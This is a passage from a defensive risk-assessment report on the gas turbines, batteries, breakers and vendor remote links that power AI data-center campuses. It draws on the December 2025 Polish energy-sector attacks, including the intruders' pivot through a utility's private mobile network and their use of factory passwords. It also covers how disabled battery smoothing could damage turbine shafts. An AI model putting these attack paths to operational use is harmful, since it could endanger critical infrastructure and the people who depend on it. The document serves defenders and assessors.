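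Cooling should therefore have its own entry in an assessment, but it is easy to miss. Stewart and colleagues' list of what each component can do has an empty row for heating, ventilation and air conditioning, and counts temperature control under the battery management system. This grouping is reasonable for analysing functions, but an assessor also needs to know what happens when the pumps and fans stop.

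The inverter controls charging and discharging. It relies on measured voltage and frequency, limits from the battery management system and instructions from higher-level controllers. Misuse could cause damaging voltages or make the battery absorb power when the campus needs it. Some designs use one central inverter for a group of battery modules, while others give each module a small inverter. A single failure has less effect when each module has its own inverter, but the small inverters probably run the same software, so one flaw could affect them all.

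A site controller coordinates the containers, and energy management software sets when they charge. Both rely on meters and on the charge level each container reports. A false report could leave the battery empty when a turbine stops. Stewart and colleagues warn that someone who alters the control logic may leave the owner unable to restore it without replacing the controllers, so recovery could be slow even if the cells are undamaged.

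A battery's settings can also affect the turbines. AI computing makes demand rise and fall rapidly, and Chaaban and colleagues explain that pulses in electrical load can twist a generator's shaft back and forth. Repeated twisting can wear out couplings and gear teeth and, in severe cases, break the shaft. The battery can smooth the load, which reduces the pulses that reach the turbine. If someone disabled this smoothing, fatigue could damage the turbine even if its own controller received no false command, so the assessor should check whether the turbines have their own torsional protection.

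Stewart and colleagues rank the inverter, the power conversion system around it and the battery management system as the components most in need of protection at a single battery. For whole fleets, they rank site controllers first. The battery management system can work in isolation, but the power conversion system has to communicate because it charges on commands from other systems.

This ranking covers possible consequences and gives little indication of how likely an attack is, because Stewart and colleagues assume that the attacker succeeds, whatever the difficulty or cost. Their scoring also reflects the grid's needs, so losing less than 300 megawatts of load counts as low. A 250-megawatt AI campus could therefore lose all its power and still receive a low score for lost load. They invite users to define their own criteria, and a campus should use the share of its computing that would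 stop.

Fox-Penner and colleagues estimate that an outage at a 100-megawatt grid battery in Texas would cost its owner $400,000 to $1.2 million a month, and that permanent damage could cost more than ten times as much. Their estimate covers remote attacks on large grid batteries and mostly counts lost electricity sales. Fluence Energy, which sells batteries, supported the work. Thomas's revenue estimate implies that 100 megawatts of idle AI computing would cost $83–100 million a month. A campus's actual loss depends on how much of its computing can continue without the battery.

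### The plant controller, breakers and gas supply

The plant controller controls which generators run, how much power each produces, how full the batteries are and how much capacity is held in reserve. It may also disconnect computing load when supply falls short. It relies on meter readings, breaker positions and reports from every unit. It has the widest reach of any controller on the campus, and the worst outcome it can directly cause is a blackout of the whole site.

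The plant controller should not be able to damage a turbine by itself, because each unit controller should reject unsafe instructions. That protection is lost if the plant controller, or the workstation that manages it, can rewrite the unit controllers' software. The assessor should find out whether the plant controller can only request a power output or can also change limits and programs. It also helps to know whether the turbines shut down or carry on at their last setting when they lose contact with the plant controller.

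Vendors name this equipment inconsistently. Chaaban and colleagues use "energy management system" for a supervisory layer that includes the battery management system and the protection relays. Fox-Penner and colleagues use it for software that runs one or several batteries, and note that utilities use it for a third system, in their control centers. Each entry in the list should therefore identify the controller by its function.

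A breaker can be operated by its protection relay, by the plant controller or by hand. Opening the wrong one cuts power to whatever it feeds. In 2015 attackers remotely opened breakers at three Ukrainian distribution companies using legitimate commands, without needing to cause an electrical fault. The attack left 225,000 customers without power for one to six hours, according to *Security of Energy Storage Systems*, a Sandia National Laboratories presentation (Trevizan, 2020).

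A breaker can let current destroy equipment if it fails to open during a short circuit, and it can damage a generator if it closes when the two sides are out of step. Many of the relays that control breakers, once electromechanical, are now small computers. Stewart and colleagues note that vulnerabilities in digital relays have made them operate wrongly. The intruders in Poland in 2025 also damaged relays. Backup relays upstream and mechanical interlocks limit the harm, as long as the same workstation cannot change every relay.

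Gas equipment is easy to leave out of the list because it may belong to a pipeline company. Turbines need gas within a certain pressure range. Compressors raise the pressure if the pipeline's is too low, and regulators reduce it if it is too high. The controllers for both rely on pressure, temperature and flow readings. A false reading or command could cut off gas to every turbine that depends on the same compressor station, including any spares. Mechanical relief and shut-off valves, which respond directly to the gas pressure, protect the pipes and turbines from excess pressure, but they cannot restore a lost gas supply.

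Trevizan lists a 2019 ransomware attack that halted a US natural gas compression facility for two days. Ransomware is malware that locks computers until the owner pays. The attackers got into the office network through a deceptive email, then reached the control network. Nothing in the case suggests that they meant to cut off a power plant. If a campus's only gas supply stopped for that long, the campus's batteries would run out well before the gas returned.

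### A controller table for any site

The table gives a starting entry for each controller, and its last column lists what the assessor should record. As in the equipment inventory, every answer needs a date and a source.

| Controller | What it may command | Inputs it relies on | Worst credible result | Separate protection to look for | Record for this site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine or engine unit controller | Fuel, speed, starting, stopping, generator breaker | Speed, temperature and pressure; requested output | Overspeed that destroys the machine | Emergency trip with its own speed sensors | Software version; number of identical units; who can load programs |
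| Generator voltage control | Rotor current, output voltage, load sharing | Voltage, current, breaker position | Damaged insulation or lost supply | Relay outside the control module | Whether control and relay functions share hardware |
| Vibration and temperature monitor | Alarms, shutdown | Sensors on bearings, shaft, gearbox and windings | Serious damage without warning, or a false shutdown | Alarm limits that the unit controller cannot change | Who can change the limits |
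| Overspeed and trip system | Fuel shut-off, generator breaker | Speed sensors, emergency buttons | No last defence against overspeed, or a false trip | Mechanical trip or a second, different trip system | Shared sensors, power, network or workstation; last test |
| Fire and gas detection | Shutdown, fire suppression | Heat, flame, smoke and gas detectors | Uncontrolled fire, or a false shutdown | Direct wiring to the trip system; manual controls | Which machines depend on one panel |
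| Battery management system | Cell disconnection, charging limits | Cell voltage, temperature and current | Thermal runaway and fire | Fuses and fire protection that work without it | Protections still active in maintenance mode |
| Battery cooling | Pumps, fans, coolant flow | Coolant and cell temperatures | Overheating that leads to fire | Temperature cut-off that works when cooling stops | Where the failure alarm appears |
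| Inverter | Charging, discharging, voltage and frequency support | Voltage, frequency, battery limits, instructions | Damaging voltage or a campus blackout | Separate relays; limits stored in each unit | Central or individual inverters; who can change settings |
| Battery site controller and energy management software | Charging schedule, load smoothing | Battery charge, meters, demand | Empty battery when the campus needs it; shaft fatigue | Local battery limits; torsional protection on turbines | Whether the campus can run without the battery |
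| Plant controller | Generator output, reserves, batteries, breakers, load disconnection | Meters, breaker positions, unit reports | Campus-wide blackout | Unit controllers that reject unsafe requests; local manual control | Whether it can change unit software; what units do if it fails |
| Breakers and protection relays | Connection and disconnection of equipment | Current, voltage, breaker position | Blackout, burned equipment or a damaged generator | Upstream relays, interlocks, synchronism check | Which relays one workstation can change |
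| Gas pressure and compression | Compressors, regulators, valves | Gas pressure, temperature and flow | Every turbine loses fuel | Relief and shut-off valves; a second fuel supply | Owner; turbines that depend on it; length of stored supply |
| Control power supply | Nothing, but controllers, breakers and oil pumps need it | Charger and battery condition | Machine cannot disconnect or stop safely | Separate supplies for control and protection | Everything that one supply feeds |

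### Many small machines or a few large ones

A campus with many small machines copes better with an isolated failure than one with a few large ones. The data center in the earlier example needs 1,000 megawatts and has 1,200 megawatts of generation. If the plant consists of three 400-megawatt turbines, losing one leaves 800 megawatts, which is 200 too few. If it has forty 30-megawatt turbines, losing one leaves 1,170 megawatts, and the computers should keep running without interruption.

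The usual calculation of how many spares a plant needs assumes that machines fail independently. Chaaban and colleagues give four spare units for a plant that must have power 99.999% of the time and whose machines are each available 95% of the time. That number is consistent with independent failures, because the chance of four particular machines being out at once would then be 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million, which is within the 10 in a million that the target allows.

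A common-cause failure violates that assumption. A target of 99.999% allows about five minutes without power a year, so a single one-hour outage of the whole fleet uses up more than eleven years of that allowance. Extra spares don't help if they run the same software. Recovery may also take longer with a large fleet, because staff may have to inspect and reset forty controllers instead of three.

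Large machines also have advantages, because there are fewer controllers to check and each machine may have stronger protection. Industry rules call for one independent overspeed system with three channels, but GE normally fits two such systems to its heavy-duty gas turbines, according to its *Protection Redundancy, Triple Redundant Systems*. But losing one large turbine removes a third of the plant in this example, and replacing it can take years.

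Buying from two manufacturers reduces the risk that one flaw stops every turbine. If twenty of the forty turbines came from each, a software fault that stopped one make would leave 600 megawatts available. The campus would have to shut down some computing but could keep most of it running. The benefit is smaller if both makes depend on the same plant controller or gas compressor station. Staff would also need spare parts and training for two kinds of machine.

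Using controllers from different manufacturers may not stop a skilled attacker. Fox-Penner and colleagues argue that industrial sites have become easier to attack because many owners now buy all their major equipment from one manufacturer. But they also describe PIPEDREAM, malware discovered in 2022 that can manipulate several kinds of industrial controller. Earlier malware of this type usually targeted one installation. A mixed fleet should therefore count as protection against a bad update or a flaw in one product, but as weaker protection against a state with time to prepare.

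For each group of identical machines, the assessor should record the largest number that a single command, update or fault could stop. If that number is greater than the number of spares, the campus should not count the spares as protection against that event.

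## Tracing vendor monitoring and other links from outside

Many controllers in a campus's power plant can exchange data with companies that have no staff on site. Each of these links gives a company legitimate remote access to the plant. An intruder who takes over the company's account, or the equipment at its end of the connection, may gain the same access.

### Who connects and why

Manufacturers often sell a long service contract with a turbine or battery, and live data helps their engineers notice wear early and bring the right part. A company that leases out turbines wants to know how many hours a customer has run them and how hard. A utility needs to know how much power a large customer draws or exports, and may need to limit that amount in an emergency. Fuel suppliers measure the gas they deliver and monitor the pipeline pressure.

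The last column of the table lists possibilities to check. The actual functions vary with the equipment and the contract.

| Outside party | Why it connects | What it may read | What it may also be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine, engine or battery maker | Fault diagnosis, warranty, updates | Temperatures, vibration, cell voltages, alarms | Change limits, install software |
| Lessor | Billing and upkeep of rented machines | Running hours, output, faults | Stop a machine, change its settings |
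| Service contractor | Repairs and tuning | Anything the engineering workstation shows | Load programs, change trip limits |
| Utility or grid operator | Metering and grid safety | Power flow, voltage, breaker positions | Open the breaker to the grid, send power limits |
| Fuel supplier | Billing and pipeline safety | Gas flow and pressure | Reduce or close the gas supply |

One machine can have several of these links. A rented turbine at Southaven, for example, might send data to its maker, its lessor and a service contractor, each through a separate modem. No public source shows which of these links exist there. The assessor should read the network diagram and also walk round the plant looking for modems, antennas and SIM cards, because the diagram may not show a modem that a supplier fitted inside the turbine package before delivery. Firms that monitor fire alarms or exhaust emissions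 may also have links, which matter if the firms' equipment shares a network with the controllers.

### Reading data, changing settings and installing software

A company that can only read data cannot stop a turbine. One that can change settings could raise a temperature limit, switch off an alarm or cut the turbine's output. One that can install software could do all of this and also rewrite the program that decides which commands the controller accepts.

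Read access still has some value to a saboteur. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, covers attacks in December 2025. It describes a power plant where intruders stole information about operations before they tried to destroy the plant's data. They had shown a particular interest in the industrial control systems. Someone who knows how much spare capacity a campus has, and when it plans maintenance, can time an attack to do the operator more harm.

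The assessor should record what each connection can carry as well as what the contract permits. A contract may limit a vendor to reading data, but most network connections carry traffic both ways. Unless hardware forces data to travel only outward, an intruder who controls one end may be able to send commands through a link the owner considers read-only.

Software installation needs a separate check. Many controllers can verify a digital signature, which shows that new software came from the manufacturer and that nobody has altered it. Some of the controllers that intruders ruined in Poland had this feature, but CERT Polska found that no site had switched it on. Even when switched on, the feature does not protect against a faulty or malicious update that the manufacturer has signed.

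If the maker of the forty turbines in the earlier example can update all of them together, a malicious update could stop more turbines than the campus has spare. The vendor's account may also give access to several customers' plants. According to CERT Polska, companies in the renewable energy industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across many sites, so one stolen password could let an intruder into all of them.

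GE Vernova, Solar Turbines and Tesla, whose equipment appears at Memphis or Abilene, all market remote support. GE Vernova runs a monitoring and diagnostics center whose engineers watch customers' turbines. Solar Turbines sells remote monitoring under the name InSight. Tesla sells software for monitoring and controlling large batteries, and it can update the batteries' software remotely. These offers do not show whether SpaceXAI or Crusoe has bought the services, or what permissions came with them. Both can be checked in the service contract and the machine's settings.

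### Polish wind and solar farms that lost contact but kept generating

The most detailed public evidence on outside links comes from Poland. On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and two combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and pipe the leftover heat to homes and other buildings. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes the campaign as the first cyberattack on the country's energy sector with a purely destructive aim.

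At the wind and solar farms, the intruders targeted the substations that connect each site to the local grid. These substations normally have no staff, so the distribution company monitors and controls them from a distance through a remote terminal unit, a small computer that relays readings and commands. The intruders damaged these units, so the distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity because the units did not regulate the turbines or solar panels.

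CERT Polska concluded that the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation as well. Its analysis found that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped. In two cases, the intruders also disabled protection relays. A site that keeps generating without a working relay has lost part of its defence against short circuits, so the harm there was greater than the uninterrupted power suggests.

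The intruders exploited ordinary security weaknesses. Every site had a remote-access gateway that was reachable from the internet and required only a password. Many devices behind it still had their factory passwords. Where an operator workstation had a different password from the usual one, the intruders failed to get in and left it undamaged. The relays would also have been safer if the installers had followed the manufacturer's instructions, which would have disabled the account the intruders used.

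A campus could also keep running after losing its utility link if its controllers do not shut down when they lose contact. The assessor should ask for a test of this.

Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* lists the features that made the Polish sites attractive to attackers. The sites were numerous and widely spread, relied heavily on remote connections, and had similar configurations. Their owners had little money for security, and many sites were too small for stricter rules to apply. Dragos has first-hand knowledge because it took part in the response, but it also has a commercial interest because it sells security for industrial equipment. Its points about remote connections and repeated configurations apply well to an AI campus with dozens of identical turbines. However, a campus has staff on site, and its owner can afford better security than the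 owner of a small solar farm.

### The large plant where security software blocked the attack

The larger heat and power plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Intruders were active in its office network between March and July 2025 and again late in the year, although CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group was responsible both times. On December 29 they tried to spread a wiper, malware that destroys files, to computers across the organisation, but security software on the machines blocked it.

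The software came from ESET, a security company, which reports that the attackers tried three versions of the wiper that day and probably failed with all of them. ESET has an interest in reporting this success, but CERT Polska independently confirms that the plant's security software stopped the attack. The samples ESET examined could damage ordinary computers and contained nothing aimed at industrial controllers. If the wiper had worked, the plant might have lost the computers its staff relied on, but it is unclear whether heat production would have stopped.

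Officials have described the danger in stronger terms than the technical findings support. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* states that the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. CERT Polska gives a similar number, but for heating customers. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* quotes a senior minister who thought the country had come "very close" to a blackout, while Poland's prime minister, according to Dragos, said the system was never at risk. CERT Polska's account is the better guide because it distinguishes what the intruders did from what their access would have allowed.

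### The smaller plant and the utility's private network

The attack on the second heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents, is the most relevant to vendor and utility links. At about 7 a.m. on December 29, the plant's steam turbine and the system that treats its process water stopped. Staff restored both quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

Contractors were doing maintenance at the time of the stoppage, and the plant's managers assumed that one of the engineers had made a mistake. They reported it only for information. CERT Polska already knew of the other attacks, so it treated the stoppage as a possible intrusion, which more than three months of analysis confirmed. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* concludes that companies should report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. A campus that is still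 installing turbines has contractors at work, so its managers could easily make the same assumption.

The investigators traced the attack to a small industrial controller with a built-in mobile modem. They first suspected that it was exposed to the internet, but records of such devices on Polish internet addresses ruled this out. The controller instead communicated with the local distribution company through a private APN, a mobile-network connection reserved for one organisation's devices and separate from the public internet.

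The distribution company used the same private network for other sites, including a wind farm that the intruders had already entered. A configuration error let any device on the network contact any other, so the intruders could get from the wind farm to the heat and power plant, although the two sites had no dealings with each other. The plant's controller still had its factory password and could reach both the operators' supervisory system and the equipment that ran the process.

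The intruders also tried to log in to the plant's main firewall, the device that filters traffic between its network and the outside, and failed each time. The firewall protected the entrance the plant's managers had thought about, but the utility's link bypassed it. An assessor who tested only the firewall would have found no problem.

For security, the distribution company required commands and readings on the link to travel over a simple serial cable, which makes it harder for an intruder at a wind farm to break into the utility. The wind farm met this requirement. But nobody had set rules for the page on which technicians configured the mobile router, and the router had a second connection to the wind farm's ordinary network. The requirement did little to protect the utility's customers from one another.

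The intruders explored the plant's network for up to eleven days before they acted. They then stopped the plant's controllers, locked the staff out of them, and changed the settings of network equipment to slow the repair. Operators began restoring the plant at about 7:30 a.m., but the intruders remained connected until about 10:10. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, which shortened the outage but erased the controllers' own records of the attack. The intruders also wrecked the controller they came in through, so investigators had to reconstruct the route from the mobile operator's records and the plant's network logs.

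CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used a private APN in this way. It surveyed several organisations and found that the same configuration error is common in Poland, and it believes the error is widespread elsewhere. It gives no figures for either claim, so the evidence does not show how many American utilities or turbine suppliers have the error. It advises plant owners who cannot inspect a private mobile network to trust it no more than the internet, and this advice applies in any country.

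Across the campaign, the intruders cut off monitoring of at least 30 sites, briefly stopped one turbine and ruined a lot of control equipment. CERT Polska reports no damage to a turbine or generator, so the attacks are strong evidence only that intruders can use an outside link to briefly stop a plant's output.

### Disagreement over who attacked Poland

All the published attributions point to Russia, but they name different groups. ESET attributes the wiper, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, a group that analysts commonly link to Russian military intelligence. ESET also blames Sandworm for the attacks that cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. Dragos blames, with moderate confidence, a group it calls ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm.

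CERT Polska reached a different conclusion by examining the hijacked servers and routers the attackers used. These matched those used by a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and others call Berserk Bear. CERT Polska found some similarity between the wiper and Sandworm's earlier tools, but considered it too slight to identify the wiper's author.

In July 2026 the British government and EU member states blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* accuses it of sabotage against Polish infrastructure, including heat and power plants. Britain lists Static Tundra and Berserk Bear among Centre 16's other names, according to the Scottish magazine Holyrood, so the governments' conclusion matches CERT Polska's. SecurityWeek's *Novel Private APN Pivot Let Hackers Sabotage Second Polish Energy Facility* still gave the older attribution, to Sandworm,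 in August. The Kremlin denies conducting such operations.

The two attributions may both be partly right. ESET's covers only the wiper, and ESET allows that another group may have broken in first and then handed over, as it saw happen in Ukraine in 2025. CERT Polska could not determine whether Sandworm took part. The hijacked servers are evidence of who carried out the intrusion, and the wiper's design is evidence of who wrote the wiper. The governments may have intelligence that would settle the question, but their statements do not include it. Centre 16 is the best-supported answer for the intrusion, and Sandworm's role is unresolved.

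Which of the two Russian agencies was responsible makes little difference to a campus's defences. CERT Polska knew of no earlier public case in which Static Tundra had destroyed anything, so an operator who finds traces of a group known for spying should not assume that it will only spy. The Record also reports that the United States and a dozen allies warned in July that Centre 16 was searching the internet for devices with weak or factory-set passwords, so its interest is not confined to Poland.

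Malware may also become harder to trace. The attackers used a second wiper against the manufacturing company, and CERT Polska judged that a language model had probably written most of it. The script had no distinctive features to compare with earlier tools, so investigators could not use it for attribution. It was not especially well written, since the method the attackers apparently chose for speed was slower than overwriting each file.

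### The British plant that stayed offline for four days

A cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*). The government has confirmed the incident without blaming anyone, but The Telegraph attributed it to hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime. The Financial Times described the site as a peaker plant, which runs only when demand is high. Many peaker plants in Britain burn gas.

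The UK power plant that went offline for days after a suspected Iran-linked attack seems more similar to an AI campus's generators than a wind farm is. But nobody has published how the attackers got in, as a former adviser to the British intelligence agency GCHQ points out in Zorz (2026), *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, so the incident can't be used as evidence about vendor links. It is also unclear whether the attackers stopped the plant directly or its owner kept it off as a precaution.

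Thomas's revenue estimate implies that a one-gigawatt campus with no other supply would lose about $110–130 million in a four-day outage. The Polish plant recovered much faster, partly because its staff had usable backups of the controllers' programs.

### Undocumented radios and foreign battery electronics

The links described so far all had an owner who knew about them. In May 2025, Reuters reported that people examining Chinese-made equipment in the United States had found communication devices that the product documents did not list. The devices were in some solar inverters, and over the preceding months others, including cellular radios, had been found in some batteries. An unlisted radio's traffic would bypass the plant's firewall, so the operator could neither see nor block it.

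The report relied on unnamed sources and did not identify the manufacturers. It also gave no count of the devices found or the equipment examined, so nobody can tell whether the radios are common or rare. No published technical report lets other engineers check what the devices were connected to or whether the devices could change anything.

An undocumented radio may also have an innocent explanation. A manufacturer may use one circuit board in several products and leave an unused modem on it, or fit a modem for its own service engineers and fail to mention it. Either would make sabotage by the manufacturer less likely, but an intruder could still get in through a forgotten modem. In the Polish case, the intruders got in through a mobile modem that was not hidden and had a legitimate purpose.

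The Reuters report is a good reason to inspect a battery or inverter before it goes into service, but it doesn't show that any particular campus has such a radio or that anyone has used one to stop a plant. The assessor can ask the supplier for a full parts list, have an engineer open a sample of units, and survey the site for unexpected radio signals. Opening the units is the stronger check, because a survey may miss a radio that isn't transmitting at the time.

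Dependence on foreign electronics goes beyond hidden radios, and the country printed on the container is a poor guide to it. Only a battery's electronics run software; its cells just store energy. Chinese companies make most of the world's lithium-ion cells, but a battery with Chinese cells depends on China mainly for replacement parts if its management system and inverter run a domestic company's software. A battery with domestic cells and a foreign inverter might accept commands or updates from abroad, subject to any legal restrictions on foreign remote access.

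For each battery, the assessor should record who wrote the software in the management system, the inverter and the site controller, who can sign an update, and which country the support staff connect from. The same questions apply to American brands, because a company can buy circuit boards or support services abroad. The assessor should also find out whether the battery would keep working if the supplier withdrew its service. A trade dispute that cut off spare controllers could put a battery out of use without any sabotage.

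### What monitoring prevents

Cutting every outside link would remove these risks but reduce safety somewhat. The usual example is the Victorian Big Battery fire, where the official investigation confirmed that the control room lacked full data while engineers were commissioning the site.

Better monitoring might have given the operators time to act, but it might not have prevented the fire. The key switch that took the Megapack offline also disabled its cooling and fuse controller, and monitoring alone would not have restored them.

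The case supports monitoring a battery from the moment it has power, but it is weaker evidence for having the manufacturer do the monitoring, because the findings concern data that should have reached the site's operators. A campus with a staffed control room could collect the same temperatures and alarms without sending any data off site.

The manufacturer's engineers see data from many similar machines and may recognise an early sign of bearing wear, or a bad batch of cells, that one customer's staff would miss. They also write the corrections for known faults. A new alarm like the one that followed the Victorian fire normally reaches existing batteries as a software update, so a campus that refused all updates would keep its known faults.

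These benefits do not all need the same permissions. Reading data provides most of the early warning, while changing settings and installing software create most of the opportunity for sabotage. A campus can send readings out continuously and still require someone on site to approve and load each change. That would slow some repairs, and delaying an urgent safety correction could be dangerous. The operator should therefore decide in advance who can approve urgent corrections at night.

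### What an air gap means at a campus with its own plant

An air-gapped network has no wired or wireless connection to anything outside it. When a company describes its campus as air-gapped, the assessor should ask which network it means. AI developers have a strong reason to isolate the computers that hold their models, which thieves would like to copy. That isolation does not extend to the turbines, which may still send data to their manufacturer through a modem in the yard. An intruder who stopped the turbines would interrupt the campus's work without getting any closer to the models.

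Some people also use the term for equipment that is simply not connected to the internet. The controller in the smaller Polish plant would have met that definition, since it communicated only over a reserved mobile network. Its owner could have truthfully said that it had no internet connection, and the turbine would still have stopped.

A complete air gap is hard to maintain at a campus connected to the grid. A utility that supplies hundreds of megawatts normally wants live readings from the customer's substation, so Colossus 2's new connection to TVA may include a data link. An off-grid campus doesn't need that link, but it depends more on its turbines and gas supply, so its operator has more reason to keep the turbine makers and the fuel supplier connected.

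Temporary connections are easier to overlook. A service engineer's laptop may have been on a hotel's internet connection the night before it is plugged into a turbine. Investigators generally believe that Stuxnet reached the isolated Iranian facility on a removable drive. At a site that receives new turbines every few weeks, contractors may connect laptops so often that controls shown as isolated on the network diagram are rarely isolated in practice.

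An operator who claims an air gap should therefore be able to explain how software updates reach the controllers. If engineers carry each update in by hand, the laptop or drive they use is a link, although a slow one that staff can inspect. If nobody updates the controllers, they will still have every flaw their makers have discovered since installation.

The claim should also include a date and a scope, as in "no outside link found on the turbine network, cabinets opened and radio survey completed on this date," so that a later reader knows what someone checked. If the only information is "air-gapped," the inventory should record it as the operator's description and list the state of each link as "unknown" until someone has checked.

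## Working out what can go wrong when the campus runs alone

A disturbance that the public grid would absorb can shut down a campus running on its own generators. The campus also needs controls for leaving the grid, rationing power, restarting and reconnecting, most of which a grid-only data center doesn't need. An assessor should ask, for each of these operations, what a false command or a missing safeguard could do.

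### What the grid normally provides

Supply and demand on a power system have to match from moment to moment. The frequency rises above its standard value, 60 cycles per second in North America, when generators produce more than customers use, and falls below it when they produce less. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) describes how close Texas came to a multi-day blackout in the winter of 2021, when extreme cold raised demand and knocked out several large gas plants. The grid operator prevented the blackout by cutting off homes and businesses until demand matched the remaining supply.

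When a campus is connected to the grid, the inertia of all the other generators on the system slows any change in frequency. This gives frequency control time to adjust the output of many power stations until supply and demand match again. In a short circuit, the same generators supply fault current, a surge large enough for protection relays to detect.

An islanded campus must provide all of this from its own machines. *Profile Screening and Frequency-Secure Operating Limit Derivation for Data Center Microgrids* (2026) lists their limits as inertia, governor speed, spare capacity and the response time of valves and other moving parts. A change of 20 megawatts is negligible on a grid that carries tens of gigawatts, but it is 8% of the demand of a 250-megawatt campus. A saboteur therefore needs to disturb much less equipment to upset an island than to upset a grid.

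### Why AI training needs load smoothing

AI training is an unusually difficult load for a small power system because thousands of processors work in lockstep. They compute at nearly full power, then all pause to exchange results, and their power use drops almost to idle. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes this pattern using measurements from real training jobs. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that one common Nvidia chip's power use drops by about 80% within milliseconds. Demand also falls when the system saves a copy of its work (a checkpoint), when processors wait for a slow network, and when a training run ends.

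Elon Musk said in an August 2024 interview that synchronized training at the first Memphis data center was changing power demand by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second (quoted in Tesla's *Battery Storage Applications at Data Centers*, 2025). No gas turbine can change its output that quickly. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) gives 0.5 megawatts per second as a possible limit for a modern 200-megawatt turbine. At that rate, a 20-megawatt change would take 40 seconds. Reciprocating engines respond faster, but still not several times a second.

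The generator's rotor absorbs any difference between the power the turbine supplies and the power the computers draw. The speed of a load change matters as much as its size. The turbine maker Siemens Energy told ERCOT, in *Impact of AI workload and E Statcom as a mitigation measure* (2025), that a sudden step in load forces large currents through a generator, while the same change made gradually adds only a little current and torque. At Colossus 1, load swings were wearing out the generator shafts, according to Holbrook and colleagues, and xAI installed its first 150 megawatts of Megapacks in response.

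Tesla reports that its batteries remove more than 70% of the variability, which would reduce a 20-megawatt swing to less than 6 megawatts. It also reports that in tests above 25 megawatts, a generator's power output, frequency and bearing movement were steadier with the Megapacks switched on. Tesla sells the batteries, and it doesn't state in its slides how long the tests ran or which generator it used. The results are good evidence that smoothing works, but weaker evidence of how well it would work at another campus.

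Independent simulations support the general claim and add an important condition. In *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026) modelled a 300-megawatt training campus with several mixes of equipment. Eight turbines rated at 40 megavolt-amperes each (roughly comparable to megawatts) could meet peak demand on paper, but the frequency swung widely. Adding two more turbines reduced the swings, but the researchers still did not recommend relying on turbines alone.

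Adding a battery helped only if it had a grid-forming inverter, which sets the voltage and frequency itself. A grid-following inverter measures the voltage around it and feeds in current to match, so it depends on another machine to set the frequency. The large swings persisted with a small grid-following battery, but voltage and frequency stayed within acceptable limits with four turbines and a 200-megavolt-ampere grid-forming battery.

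Ghosh and colleagues note that the two kinds of inverter have essentially the same hardware but differ in their control software. Someone who changed the software or its operating mode could therefore remove most of the smoothing while the battery still appeared to be in service. The assessor should record which mode the battery uses in each operating state, who can change it, and whether a change raises an alarm in the control room.

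Some smoothing systems also depend on communication, because a controller measures the computing load and then tells the battery how to respond. Tesla finds this too slow for the fastest swings, so it adds grid-forming control. That control relies mostly on the voltage at the battery's own terminals, so it should keep working if the network between the computers and the battery fails. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) still describes high-performance smoothing as an open design problem. Another approach is to forecast the load one second ahead and prepare the battery for it. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) cites simulations in which this substantially reduced frequency swings, but the forecast is one more input that could be late or false.

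### What should happen if the smoothing stops

Losing the battery's power smoothing can wear out the turbines' shafts, so the battery's controls are in effect part of turbine protection. Changes to the smoothing settings should need the same approval as changes to a turbine's trip limits.

The battery may also be supplying much of the power. In the mix that Ghosh and colleagues recommend, the four turbines can provide at most about 160 of the campus's 300 megawatts. If the battery disconnected at full load, the campus would lose the battery's smoothing and at least 140 megawatts of supply at once. An assessor should ask for a simulation or test of that event, because a design that looks well balanced in normal operation may be unable to handle it safely.

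Loss of smoothing can also have legal consequences. According to Holbrook and colleagues, modern low-emission turbines keep their emissions low only above roughly half of full output. Large swings can push output below that level, which sharply increases pollution. A campus could therefore breach its air permit without any mechanical damage.

The safest response starts with the computers, because they cause the swings. Choukse and colleagues propose a "backstop", a system that watches power use across the data center for early signs of instability. It first slows the computing or reshapes the load. If that fails, it disconnects circuits. The turbines' own torsional protection should back up this system and work independently of it.

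The computing load should come down gradually wherever possible. NVIDIA points out that a sudden drop leaves the generators producing more energy than the campus can use. When the campus runs alone, no other customers can use the surplus. An automatic response that switched off every computer at once could stop the swings but cause a worse disturbance.

The computers can also do some of the smoothing. Nvidia's GB200 processors have settings that limit how quickly power use rises or falls, keep it above a minimum, and hold it there for a while after work stops. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, setting the minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Software can have a similar effect by giving idle processors dummy calculations. According to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), such software completely removed the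 training pulses on a large cluster. *EasyRider* describes a third method, a power supply in each rack that stretches millisecond swings into ramps of thirty seconds or more.

These measures are valuable because an intruder who disabled the central battery would not automatically disable them. But they also place some of the controls that the power plant relies on in the computing network. A cloud provider can program the processors' power settings remotely, and engineers can turn the software smoother on or off with a single setting. On some campuses, one company manages those settings and another runs the turbines, and the people changing the settings may not know that the turbines depend on them. The power plant's operator should set a limit on load swings that no training job can override, and receive an alarm if a job exceeds it.

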